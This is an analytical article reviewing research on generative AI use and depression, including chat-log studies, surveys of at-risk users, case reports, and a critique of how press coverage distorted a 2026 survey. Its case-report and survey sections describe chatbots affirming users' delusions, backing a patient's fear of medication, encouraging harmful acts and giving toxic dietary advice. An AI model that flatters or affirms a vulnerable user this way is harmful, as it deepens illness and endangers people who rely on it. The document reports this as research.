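The study also cannot show whether ChatGPT made anyone feel better or worse, because participants filled in the PHQ-8 only once. Conversations may change with mood, but the evidence is slight. In the two weeks before the questionnaire, the period it covers, 3.4% of high scorers' conversations showed sustained self-criticism or hopelessness, compared with 2.0% over their whole histories. Among low scorers, the figures were 0.9% and 0.7%. This pattern could arise because people talked to ChatGPT about a bad fortnight or because ChatGPT helped to make the fortnight bad. Sehgal and colleagues did not test whether the increase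 was larger than expected by chance, and only 163 high scorers had conversations in that period. Repeating the questionnaire every month alongside the chat records would be a much better test.

### A small group of emotional users

OpenAI has far more conversations to study, but knows less about the people who have them. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, used software to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or ChatGPT calling someone by a pet name. No human read the conversations. Perlis and colleagues cite this report in the January paper as early evidence of risk from prolonged daily use.

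The researchers focused on Advanced Voice Mode, in which people speak to ChatGPT. They compared a random sample of its users with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. The power users' conversations contained more emotional cues of every kind. For most cues, though, most power users showed them in fewer than 1% of their conversations or never. Only the top tenth showed the cues regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations.

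Phang and colleagues then followed the power users over three months. Most showed little change or a decline in emotional cues, while a small group showed an increase. The researchers say they cannot tell whether the chatbot or something in the person's life, such as a divorce, caused these changes.

The analysis is good evidence that emotional use is concentrated in a few people, but weaker evidence about how many there are. In an earlier comparison, most cues were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text, so the heaviest voice users are a poor guide to the average person typing a question. The researchers also did not measure depressive symptoms, and emotional cues might rise for other reasons, such as someone starting to speak affectionately to ChatGPT because they are happy with it.

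### What "personal use" mostly means

A separate study of ordinary ChatGPT messages found that only 1.9% were about relationships and personal reflection. Another 0.4% were about games and role-play, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. Co-author David Deming explains in *ChatGPT really does offer mundane* that a language model sorted each message into one of 24 topics, using up to ten earlier messages as context. The biggest groups of topics were practical guidance (28.3%), writing (28.1%) and looking for information (21.3%).

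These figures make it hard to interpret "personal use" in the January study as emotional support. In mid-2025, around the time of the study's survey, 73% of messages were unrelated to work. Even if the 1.9% of messages about relationships and personal reflection were all in that group, they would make up only 2.6% of it. The rest might be about things like recipes, homework or home repairs.

The true share of emotional messages could be somewhat higher, because a question about how to sleep better during a divorce might be classified under "health, fitness, beauty or self-care". OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* puts 11% of use in a broader category, "expressing", which includes personal reflection, exploration and play. But even if the true share were three times the 1.9% figure, emotional messages would make up only about 8% of non-work messages.

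However, the same share of messages can come from a few people or from many. Suppose 100 people send 100 messages each, and 190 of the 10,000 messages are about relationships or personal reflection. Two people might have sent nearly all of them, or 95 people might have sent two each. The first case resembles what Phang and colleagues found among power users. But the chat histories suggest that occasional use is common too, since even among people with few depressive symptoms, an average of 3.1% of conversations were about mental health. The low share of messages is therefore compatible with the surveys in which a third of young adults had used AI for support at some point.

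It is less compatible with a *Harvard Business Review* article that, according to Deming, named "therapy and companionship" as the top use of generative AI. That article relied on online forums, where people are more likely to describe a chatbot's help with a breakup than its help converting ounces to grams. Even on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum, few posts are about emotional support or therapy, though *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) reports that their share rose from 0.7% in January 2023 to 3.0% later on. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), Karnam, Dash and colleagues likewise found that people seldom treated ChatGPT as a companion, but gradually did so more often. These conversations were often about mental health.

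So emotional use has probably grown since spring 2025, when respondents answered the survey used in the January study. At that time, ticking "personal use" indicated very little about whether someone confided in AI.

### Could a small average hide serious harm?

If only a few people use AI for emotional reasons, an average across all users could miss what happens to them. Perlis thinks AI may worsen some people's mood and improve others', and told NBC News, in an interview reposted by 1001rss, that the worsening could mean "substantially greater levels of depression". The idea is plausible, but the January survey's one-point average difference does not establish it.

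Finding frequent users who got worse would not show that AI harmed them, because people's moods change anyway. Suppose AI affects nobody, and the change in PHQ-9 scores between two surveys averages zero, with a standard deviation of 4 points. About one in ten people would still get worse by five points or more, whether or not they used AI frequently. A researcher who interviewed only the frequent users would find many who seemed to have been harmed by AI.

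To test the idea, researchers could first identify the participants thought to be vulnerable, such as those who confide in a chatbot, live alone or have been depressed before, and then ask a random half of all participants to give up AI. If Perlis is right, symptoms should fall noticeably in some of these groups and perhaps rise in others. The experiment would have to be large to detect this. In one the size of Zhao and colleagues' two-week break from AI, a group that made up a tenth of the participants would have only about 30 people giving up AI and 30 still using it, and the difference in their PHQ-9 scores would have a margin of error of more than three points.

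Another method doesn't require researchers to guess who is vulnerable. If AI harms some people and helps others, scores should be more spread out among those who use it, even if the average stays the same. Suppose AI raises the scores of a random 10% of users by 5 points, lowers those of another 10% by 5 points and does nothing to the rest:

1. The average effect is zero.
2. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the effects is 0.1 × 5² + 0.1 × 5² = 5.
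3. In the January survey, the standard deviation was 6.7, so the variance without AI would be about 6.7² = 44.9.
4. With AI, it would be 44.9 + 5 = 49.9, which gives a standard deviation of 7.1.

A randomised experiment would need roughly 2,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this increase if scores were bell-shaped. PHQ-9 scores aren't, so it would need more. Detecting the increase would show that AI's effects vary from person to person, but it wouldn't identify the people AI harms.

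Researchers could study effects on individuals by having each person switch between using AI and avoiding it several times, in a random order. If someone feels worse in all four fortnights with AI than in the paired fortnights without it, the difference is probably not just chance, though one person in 16 would get that result by chance.

*Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* found no significant variation, which is evidence against a large harmed group but provides little information about a small one with a distinctive way of using chatbots. According to HMP Global Learning Network, people with existing psychiatric conditions, socially isolated people and those whose technology use is already a problem may still be at risk.

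### Young adults with signs of psychosis risk

Researchers have started to survey some of these groups directly. For *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux (2026) surveyed 952 Americans aged 18 to 25 in July 2025. They used a 21-item questionnaire about early signs of psychosis, such as unusual suspicions, and how distressing people found them. In total, 28% of respondents reached the cut-off for "elevated risk". Far fewer will ever develop a psychotic illness, so the label means only that a clinical assessment might be worthwhile.

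People at elevated risk were about as likely as others to have tried generative AI, but more likely to use it intensively.

| Among those who had used generative AI | Low risk | Elevated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Use it several times a day | 9.9% | 22.0% |
| See AI as a friend | 28.9% | 50.6% |
| See AI as a therapist | 22.0% | 46.5% |
| "AI has shown me how others are trying to control my actions" | 6.1% | 25.3% |
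| "AI provides me facts about how others are working to harm me" | 3.1% | 17.0% |

The questions about control and harm overlap with the questionnaire that defined the groups. A person who is suspicious of others will probably agree with more statements about being watched or controlled, including those that mention AI. Buck and Maheux acknowledge that their measures may overlap, and that they cannot tell whether AI use affects symptoms, symptoms affect AI use, or something else affects both.

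Of the young adults in this survey who used AI several times a day, 47% were at elevated risk, compared with 26% of those who used it less. If the same is true of older adults, frequent users include a disproportionate number of people with psychiatric problems, some of which began before they used a chatbot. Perlis and colleagues said they could not account for earlier psychiatric diagnoses in the January survey, and these figures make that a more serious concern.

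### People with suicidal thoughts

For *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 American adults who had experienced mental health problems in the past year and used AI for support. Of these, 51.5% had had suicidal thoughts in that year.

Of the participants, 71.3% were in therapy, taking psychiatric medication or both, so most were not using AI for lack of access to care. The most common reason for turning to AI instead of a person was not wanting to burden or worry anyone (62.4%), while 30.7% said professional help was too expensive. One participant in therapy used AI to calm down from panic attacks for this reason.

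Three-quarters of participants often found the conversations helpful, and 3.0% often found them harmful. People with and without suicidal thoughts reported similar benefits. But those with suicidal thoughts relied on AI more, felt more attached to it and reported more bad experiences.

Altogether, 54.0% said a chatbot had at least rarely encouraged or normalised something harmful, discouraged them from talking to other people, or reinforced an unfounded belief. The figure was 66.7% among those who had actively thought about suicide and 90.5% among the 21 people who had spent time in a psychiatric hospital that year.

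This is the best support here for Perlis's idea that averages conceal a vulnerable minority, but it is indirect. People in a crisis may ask about riskier subjects or remember a clumsy reply more vividly, so the chatbot may not have made their condition worse. Varadarajan and colleagues did not measure whether anyone's symptoms changed. Their survey also could not include people who had died, were too ill to take part, or had stopped using AI more than a year earlier after a bad experience.

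Harmful replies were not noticeably more common among people who used AI more often for support (a correlation of 0.07), although with 202 participants a modest association is still possible. If what people discuss and how ill they are matter more than how often they use AI, asking about frequency would be a poor way to find those at risk.

The survey also found that people whose chatbot had suggested a professional or a crisis service were no more likely to report contacting a professional afterwards. This is a reason not to judge chatbots only by how often they recommend professional help. People whose chatbot had suggested contacting a friend or relative were more likely to report contacting someone they trusted, but this might be because chatbots make that suggestion mainly to people who have someone to call.

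Varadarajan and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Buck and Maheux put the number of users at 700 million in July 2025, so this would be about a million people a week. This figure estimates how many people in danger talk to ChatGPT and doesn't show whether ChatGPT contributed to the danger.

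### Case reports

The most severe harms appear in case reports. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a July 2026 review of delusions and other problems linked to chatbots, analyzes 35 publications, which it calls "reported instances". Only five describe a single patient and three describe a series of patients. The rest include commentaries, literature reviews, a test of ChatGPT on invented patients and a 2005 experiment on relationships with computers. The review's table also lists psychotic symptoms as the clinical picture in Zhang and colleagues' survey of depression among Chinese students. This is probably a mistake, since the wording closely matches the next entry.

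In one case, a 26-year-old woman came to believe she was communicating with a dead relative after talking to a chatbot through two nearly sleepless nights. The chatbot told her she was not crazy. She needed hospital treatment, and the delusions returned after she had stopped taking her antipsychotic medication. She also had a history of depression and anxiety and had been taking stimulants. Lack of sleep, the stimulants and the chatbot may all have contributed.

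In another case, a 19-year-old man being treated for a first episode of psychosis spent hours a day with a chatbot he called Noah. The chatbot supported his fear of medication, and he stopped taking his medication properly. He improved after doctors switched him to a long-acting injection, helped him change how he used the chatbot and restored his contact with other people. Because these changes were made together, nobody can say how much the change in chatbot use helped. The case does show how chatbot use could plausibly cause harm in a way that a questionnaire about frequency of use would not detect.

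The clearest case of cause and effect involves a 60-year-old man with no reported psychiatric history. He replaced table salt with a toxic substance after getting bad information from a chatbot, and the poisoning caused paranoia and hallucinations. The harm came from a factual error, not from the chatbot's emotional support.

The review proposes that a "delusional feedback loop" explains many of the cases. A vulnerable person tells a chatbot about a distorted belief, the chatbot affirms it, and repeated conversations strengthen the belief. The chat records in some cases show chatbots affirming delusions, but it is harder to establish whether this made the delusions last longer, because delusions often persist without encouragement.

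One well-documented case can be enough to show that a harm is possible, but working out how common it is also requires knowing how many people used chatbots and came to no harm, and how many would have become ill anyway. Suppose that 3 in every 10,000 people have a first psychotic episode each year and that chatbots have no effect on this. Among 700 million users, there would still be 210,000 first episodes a year. Many of those people would have been talking to a chatbot beforehand, so doctors could publish many case reports even if chatbots had caused none of the episodes.

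Case reports can also make a harm look rarer than it is, because doctors don't routinely ask patients about AI and few write up what they find. In the review's largest clinical series, a big psychiatric service's records from September 2022 to June 2025 contained 38 patients with potentially harmful chatbot use. Delusions were the most common problem, though some patients had become more depressed or suicidal. To calculate a rate, researchers would need to know how many of the service's patients used chatbots. To estimate the harm, they would also need to know how often similar patients who didn't use chatbots got worse.

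## How the world's press reported the study

*JAMA Network Open* issued a two-sentence press release for the January survey, which is reproduced in *Is AI use linked to depression?*, a page for journalists on the Australian Science Media Centre's site Scimex. The journal said that AI use "was significantly associated with greater depressive symptoms", that the difference varied by age, and that more work was needed to find out whether AI was the cause. The release contained no percentages and did not mention chatbots or emotional support.

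Reporters who wanted numbers had to look in the paper, and some seem to have read only the Key Points box at the top. One sentence in the box contains both the 30% higher odds and the phrase "particularly among younger users". Scimex paraphrased that sentence in its summary, and the news agencies Anadolu and dpa also relied on it.

### How the story spread

Three American news organisations, NBC News, HealthDay and MedPage Today, wrote stories that other outlets copied or summarised. NBC used the word "advice" in its headline, according to *Using AI for Advice or Other Personal Reasons Is Linked to Depression*, a notice from Dartmouth's Geisel School of Medicine. The survey had not asked about advice, but the word "linked" was accurate. NBC also quoted the Dartmouth researcher Nicholas Jacobson as saying, "We don't know enough about this." Yahoo News picked up the story.

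MedPage Today, a news site for doctors, followed the paper closely. A passage from its article, quoted in *Regular AI Chatbot Use Tied To Higher Levels Of Depressive Symptoms*, a short summary for psychiatrists, refers to "regular use of generative artificial intelligence" and correctly compares daily users' scores with those of people who never used AI. But that summary's headline contains the phrase "AI Chatbot Use", as does the headline of another summary, by Gamble (2026) in *Mass General Study*. Either MedPage's headline had already changed "AI" to "AI chatbot" or both summarisers made the same change.

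HealthDay, a news service that sells health stories to other websites, wrote one version for the public and another for clinicians. Sartin's Discount Drugs, a pharmacy in Gulfport, Mississippi, carried the public version, *Spending A Lot Of Time With AI Chatbots?* (2026). It begins with a question about whether readers spend "hours chatting with AI programs" and continues, "Odds are you might be suffering from depression." But 68% of daily users scored below 10 on the PHQ-9, so the odds were about two to one against. The survey also had no questions about how many hours people spent with AI or whether they chatted with it. Eight days later, HealthDay (2026) told clinicians that symptoms were "modestly but statistically significantly greater" and gave the odds ratio of 1.29.

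The public version changed further as other sites reused it. On a WINK News website, HealthDay's opening became "Most likely, you are suffering from depression." Someone had probably translated the story into another language and back. The psychiatrist Sunny Tang is "she" in the pharmacy's copy but "he" in this one, an easy mistake when translating from a language such as Spanish, which often leaves pronouns out.

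961 Today (2026) credited its story to "Medical Express", probably the science news site Medical Xpress. It quoted the researchers as saying that AI use was "closely associated with depression". They had written "significantly associated", which refers to statistical significance rather than strength, and the correlation was weak, at about 0.05. The quotation also includes "such as anxiety and irritability", which appears to be HealthDay's explanation moved inside the quotation marks.

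The Turkish news agency Anadolu distributed the story in Asia. Malay Mail ran it in Malaysia on 22 January, saying that the odds of depression "jumped" among daily users, which wrongly suggests that the researchers observed a rise. It also described the comparison group as "occasional users", although 61% of that group had never used AI. In Kazakhstan, El.kz ran almost the same text under a less accurate headline, *Daily AI chatbot use linked to 30% higher depression risk*.

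Another Malaysian newspaper, The Star, ran a story from the German agency dpa under the headline *Survey suggests link between chatbot dependency and depression*. The survey did not measure dependency. The word probably comes from the paper's introduction, where Perlis and colleagues mention an earlier report of dependence in "a subset of users" of ChatGPT. The agency attributed the dependence to "AI users" in general, and whoever wrote the headline treated it as the new finding. The agency also called the survey "two-month-long", which might suggest that researchers followed people for two months. They collected answers for just over five weeks, and each person answered once.

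Two other sites altered the findings more. Pakistan's Geo News published an article titled *Using AI for emotional advice causes depression, anxiety*, and the medical site TribeMD misunderstood one of the survey's basic figures. The table compares some of the altered statements with the original findings.

| What Perlis and colleagues found or asked | Altered version | Outlet |
|---|---|---|
| Asked how often people used "Artificial intelligence (AI)" | People who "chat with" AI | Malay Mail |
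| 87.1% of daily users ticked "personal use" | 87.1% of participants used AI for "personal recommendations, emotional support and advice" | Geo News |
| 5.3% used AI multiple times a day | 5.3% were "using chatbots for mental health support" | TribeMD |
| Daily users had 30% higher odds of a high score | "30% more likely" | Sartin's Discount Drugs |
| Daily users had 30% higher odds of a high score | "30% higher depression risk" | El.kz |
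| An association whose cause is unknown | AI "causes depression, anxiety" | Geo News |
| No significant association at ages 18 to 24 | Younger users "particularly vulnerable" | Malay Mail |

### From "AI" to "chatbots"

Replacing "AI" with "chatbots" was the most common change and probably the least harmful. Perlis and colleagues had already narrowed the term by using "generative AI" in their title, although the survey question was about AI in general. They had some justification, since respondents gave nearly the same answers when asked about generative AI.

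The word "chat" affects how people read the rest of the story. Someone can use generative AI to fix a spreadsheet formula or make a birthday card without having much of a conversation. A reader who learns that people "chat with" AI every day and are depressed will more easily imagine a lonely person typing at midnight.

### From "personal use" to emotional support

Changing "personal use" to "emotional support" was more serious because it credited the survey with a finding it did not make. *Study Raises Concerns Over Using AI Chatbots For Emotional Support* (2026), published by MediaOne in India, made emotional support the subject of the whole article. According to MediaOne, 87.1% of daily users turned to AI "for personal reasons such as advice, suggestions, or emotional support". In Pennsylvania, MyChesCo's *Daily AI Chatbot Use Linked to Higher Rates of Depression, Study Finds* listed recommendations,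 advice, help with decisions and emotional support.

These lists and the one in Geo News are so similar that they probably have a common source. MyChesCo took a quotation by Roy Perlis from the website Medical News Today, but none of the three outlets says where its list came from. The respondents saw no such list and ticked a box labelled only "personal use".

Geo News then applied the 87.1% to everyone in the survey. That cannot be right, because 54.4% of participants said they had never used AI. Only 38.2% ticked "personal use", and many of them used AI once a month or less. TribeMD misreported the 5.3% figure, which measures how often people used AI, not why they used it.

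Reporters were not entirely to blame for emphasizing emotional support, since a journalist who had read the paper's introduction and interviewed Perlis could easily have thought the survey was about therapy. Perlis and colleagues open with reports of delusions and suicide among chatbot users, and mention a chatbot built for people with mental health problems. In the discussion, they suggest that frequent use may go with poorer mental health "particularly outside of work or school tasks". In the interview quoted by MyChesCo, Perlis described chatbots as help for people "who otherwise cannot access talk therapy".

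Press coverage also mixed in findings from other studies. In February, Free Malaysia Today's *Could daily AI chatbot use be linked to higher depression symptoms?* (2026) added that over 65% of a group of users had sought help from AI at least monthly and that more than 90% had found the advice helpful. These figures match the early 2025 survey by McBain and colleagues, who asked Americans aged 12 to 21 about mental health advice. Readers could have assumed that the adults in the January study were also using AI for mental health advice.

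In California, KTVU's *AI use linked to higher rates of depressive symptoms* did something similar with an interview. Its expert, Mill Brown, is chief medical officer of Spring Health, a mental health care provider. Brown said earlier surveys had found mental health support to be among the most common reasons for using AI, then advised against relying on AI for such support. The advice may be sensible, but the January survey can't support it, and Brown's employer sells an alternative.

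Some outlets made a subtler error by combining how often people used AI with what they used it for. MyChesCo wrote that people who used chatbots "daily for personal reasons" had more symptoms, and dpa compared people who used AI personally several times a day with those who used it only at the office. Perlis and colleagues reported neither comparison. Because 87.1% of daily users ticked "personal use", the result for daily personal users would probably be close to that for all daily users. dpa's comparison with office users is much less reliable, because only 277 daily users had not ticked "personal use".

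KTVU and HMP Global Learning Network's *Frequent Generative AI Use Linked to Increased Depressive Symptoms* both described people who used AI "primarily" for personal reasons. But the survey let people select multiple purposes and didn't ask which was the main one. A lawyer who used AI to draft contracts all day and asked it for a recipe at night would have counted as a personal user.

### From odds to risk, and from association to cause

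HealthDay's public version reported 30% higher odds as "about 30% more likely", when about 20% would have been closer. It then reported "a 54% higher risk" for people aged 45 to 64 and "32% higher odds" for people aged 25 to 44, although both figures are odds ratios from the same analysis. Public Health Post's *AI-Generated Depression* likewise described daily users aged 45 to 64 as "50% more likely" to have symptoms.

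South First, an Indian news site, reported in *Using AI every day?* (2026) that daily users were 29% more likely to show moderate depression "than non-users", but the odds ratio compares daily users with everyone who used AI less often. The article also printed the original shares, 32% of daily users and 25.9% of other people. These are more useful than any of the ratios because they show that the gap was about six people in 100.

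Geo News made the strongest causal claim. Its headline says that using AI for emotional advice "causes depression, anxiety", and the article does not warn readers that the researchers had not shown this. Public Health Post and South First were more careful in their articles, which described the result as an association, than in their headlines. Public Health Post's headline used the phrase "AI-Generated Depression", which clearly implies that AI caused the depression, and South First's suggested that personal use "might be behind" the symptoms.

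Public Health Post also made the symptoms sound worse than the published results justify. It described them as "notably greater" and gave thoughts of death or suicide as the example. The PHQ-9 includes a question about such thoughts, but Perlis and colleagues reported differences in the total score, which could equally come from tiredness or bad sleep. They called those differences modest. The photograph with the article shows a teenage boy at a laptop, although the survey included no one under 18.

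Most outlets explained that the direction of the link was unknown. HealthDay and Anadolu both raised the possibility that depressed people turn to AI, dpa said that the survey did not show which came first, and Brown told KTVU that the study "shows correlation, not causation". MediaOne reported a similar warning from the ethicist Jodi Halpern. None of these five stories mentioned that the researchers had left "personal use" undefined. Reporters seem more used to asking whether a correlation is causal than what a survey question meant.

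### Mistakes that began in the paper

The claim about younger users came from the paper's Key Points box, but it does not match the paper's results by age. Malay Mail reworded it to say that younger users "appeared particularly vulnerable to the mental health effects", which also assumed that AI had effects. TribeMD wrote that younger adults showed "stronger correlations". In The Star, dpa quoted the Key Points on younger users and, two paragraphs later, the paper's discussion on people aged 45 to 64, without mentioning the conflict. Journalists can reasonably expect a paper's summary to agree with its results, so most of the blame belongs to the researchers and the journal.

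HealthDay's public version avoided this mistake. Its writer took the age figures from the results and reported that middle-aged adults had the higher odds. South First also gave the correct range, 25 to 64.

Another mistake came from misreading the phrase "highest estimates" in the paper's abstract, which refers to differences between groups, not levels of symptoms. HealthDay told clinicians that "the highest levels of depressive symptoms" were among people who used AI personally or were aged 25 to 64. Harvard Kennedy School, where one of the researchers works, made a similar claim. The paper's main table gives average scores only for daily users and everyone else, so it does not show how depressed people who used AI personally were.

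The age group with the larger gap in depression between daily AI users and other people can have the lower rate of depression overall. Suppose 40% of people in their twenties have high depression scores whether or not they use AI daily, while among people in their fifties, 28% of daily users and 20% of the rest do. The odds ratio would be about 1.5 for the older group and 1 for the younger one, yet high scores would be far more common in the younger group. Public Health Post therefore had no good reason to write that daily users aged 45 to 64 gave "the highest reports of depression".

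The study's Key Points use the words "at least moderate depression" for what was only a questionnaire score, and almost every news story repeated the word "depression." MyChesCo also reported a "dose-response" relationship and attributed the term to the researchers, but the paper does not use the term in describing its results, which did not show that pattern among the heaviest users. However, the Key Points say that "greater levels of AI use" went with more symptoms, which most readers would take to mean the same thing.

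### The experts whom few reporters quoted

From the day of publication, journalists could get better advice from the UK's Science Media Centre, which offered comments from three experts. One of them, David Harley, said that "personal, work or school" was an uninformative way to divide up AI use. The HealthDay, Anadolu and dpa stories quote none of the three. Scimex, which offered Australian journalists the same basic service, included no expert comment and used the misleading phrase about younger users.

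Harley also asked whether the results would apply outside the United States, a question that should have interested editors in Pakistan, India and Malaysia. He said workplace use, for example, might differ. Lee later added that AI might become a more acceptable source of emotional support in some societies than in others, depending on how freely people discuss their feelings and how easily they can see a therapist. Foreign outlets generally made clear that the participants were American but did not discuss whether their own readers might differ.

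Chris Ferguson, the psychologist who thought the association too small to worry about, warned that people often hype weak evidence during a "technology moral panic" and that the resulting fear can be profitable. Some of the coverage fits that description, especially the headlines from Geo News and Public Health Post. But most of the errors look more like the result of haste. Copying a number from a summary, shortening "higher odds" to "more likely" and adding a familiar example to "personal use" all make a story quicker to write, and a reporter can do any of them without meaning to frighten people.

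### Much less news in May

In May 2026, the same team's emulated trial found no association between frequent AI use and later depressive symptoms. One web search for news about it turned up a single report, from HMP Global Learning Network, a publisher for health professionals. Ten searches for news about the January survey turned up more than 20 pages.

This is weak evidence that the press paid less attention to the May study. Ten searches for the January study would find more than one search for the May study, and several of the ten were for articles already known to exist. All the searches were in English, so they would have missed most coverage of either study in other languages. Many of the January pages were copies or summaries of a few original stories. But if NBC, HealthDay or a big agency had covered the May study, even one search might have been expected to find a copy.

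HMP Global Learning Network covered both studies, so its readers could learn that the evidence had changed. Its May headline, *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression*, was wrong in the opposite direction. The team had found a link in January, and in May it did not find a greater rise in symptoms among frequent users over the following months. The article itself was more careful and mentioned that some vulnerable people might still be at risk.

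### Advice to clinicians

Some medical outlets used the January survey to give practical advice. On 22 January, *Daily AI use tied to higher depressive symptoms* (2026), from Epocrates, a reference service for doctors, recommended discussing AI use with patients, "particularly younger adults". Gamble's summary of the MedPage story likewise suggested monitoring patients who use AI, "especially in younger adults", even though it had just given the affected ages as 25 to 64. Both outlets had turned the phrase in the Key Points box into advice about whom to ask. A doctor who followed it strictly might have questioned a 20-year-old and not a 55-year-old, although the survey's evidence was stronger for people of the older patient's age.

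HMP Global Learning Network gave broader advice. It suggested asking about AI and other technology during mental health assessments, especially with younger and middle-aged adults, but said specific recommendations would require studies that follow people over time. After the May study, it advised clinicians not to regard AI use by itself as a major risk factor for depression in the general population for now. The study itself, *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes*, recommended continued monitoring in case some groups were at risk.

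Some reasons to ask patients about AI don't depend on either study. In April, Michigan Public's *'How are you using AI?' Your therapist should ask you that question* (2026) reported that a specialist named Saba and a co-author recommended that therapists find out what patients get from chatbots and what they don't. Saba also suggested that patients could bring their chatbot conversations to therapy. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association said the recommendations agreed with the association's advice from November 2025, two months before the survey came out.

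Asking patients what they discuss with AI is probably more useful than asking how often they use it. Someone may use ChatGPT 20 times a day to write code and have nothing worrying to report, but a person who asks it once a week whether life is worth living needs help immediately.

Perlis and colleagues' advice for researchers received less attention. South First quoted their suggestion that randomised trials of AI's benefits should measure mood and anxiety as well as productivity. For example, a company testing whether an AI assistant helps staff write reports faster could easily add the PHQ-9.

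### What Americans thought in June

A Pew survey of 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026 asked how chatbots affect people who use them for support (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*). More Americans thought that chatbots harmed people with depression than thought they helped.

| View of chatbots used for support | Depression | Loneliness | Stress |
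|---|---|---|---|
| Do more to hurt | 36% | 39% | 29% |
| Do more to help | 17% | 19% | 22% |
| Neither | 14% | 14% | 18% |
| Not sure | 33% | 27% | 31% |

The poll does not show that coverage of the January survey caused these opinions. To test that, pollsters would have had to ask the same people the same question before and after they read the stories. Americans had also learned about chatbots in other ways, including through their own experience and the high-profile cases that Kikuchi and colleagues mention. The poll question was about using chatbots for support, which the January survey did not measure, so the survey's results could not have shown whether the public was right.

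Adults under 30 were the most likely to say that chatbots hurt people with depression (41%, compared with 32% of those aged 65 and over), even though younger adults use chatbots for emotional support more than older ones do. They chose "hurt" more often mainly because more of them had an opinion; only 20% were unsure, compared with 46% of those aged 65 and over. Among people who chose either "hurt" or "help", 64% of those under 30 chose "hurt", compared with 80% of the oldest group.
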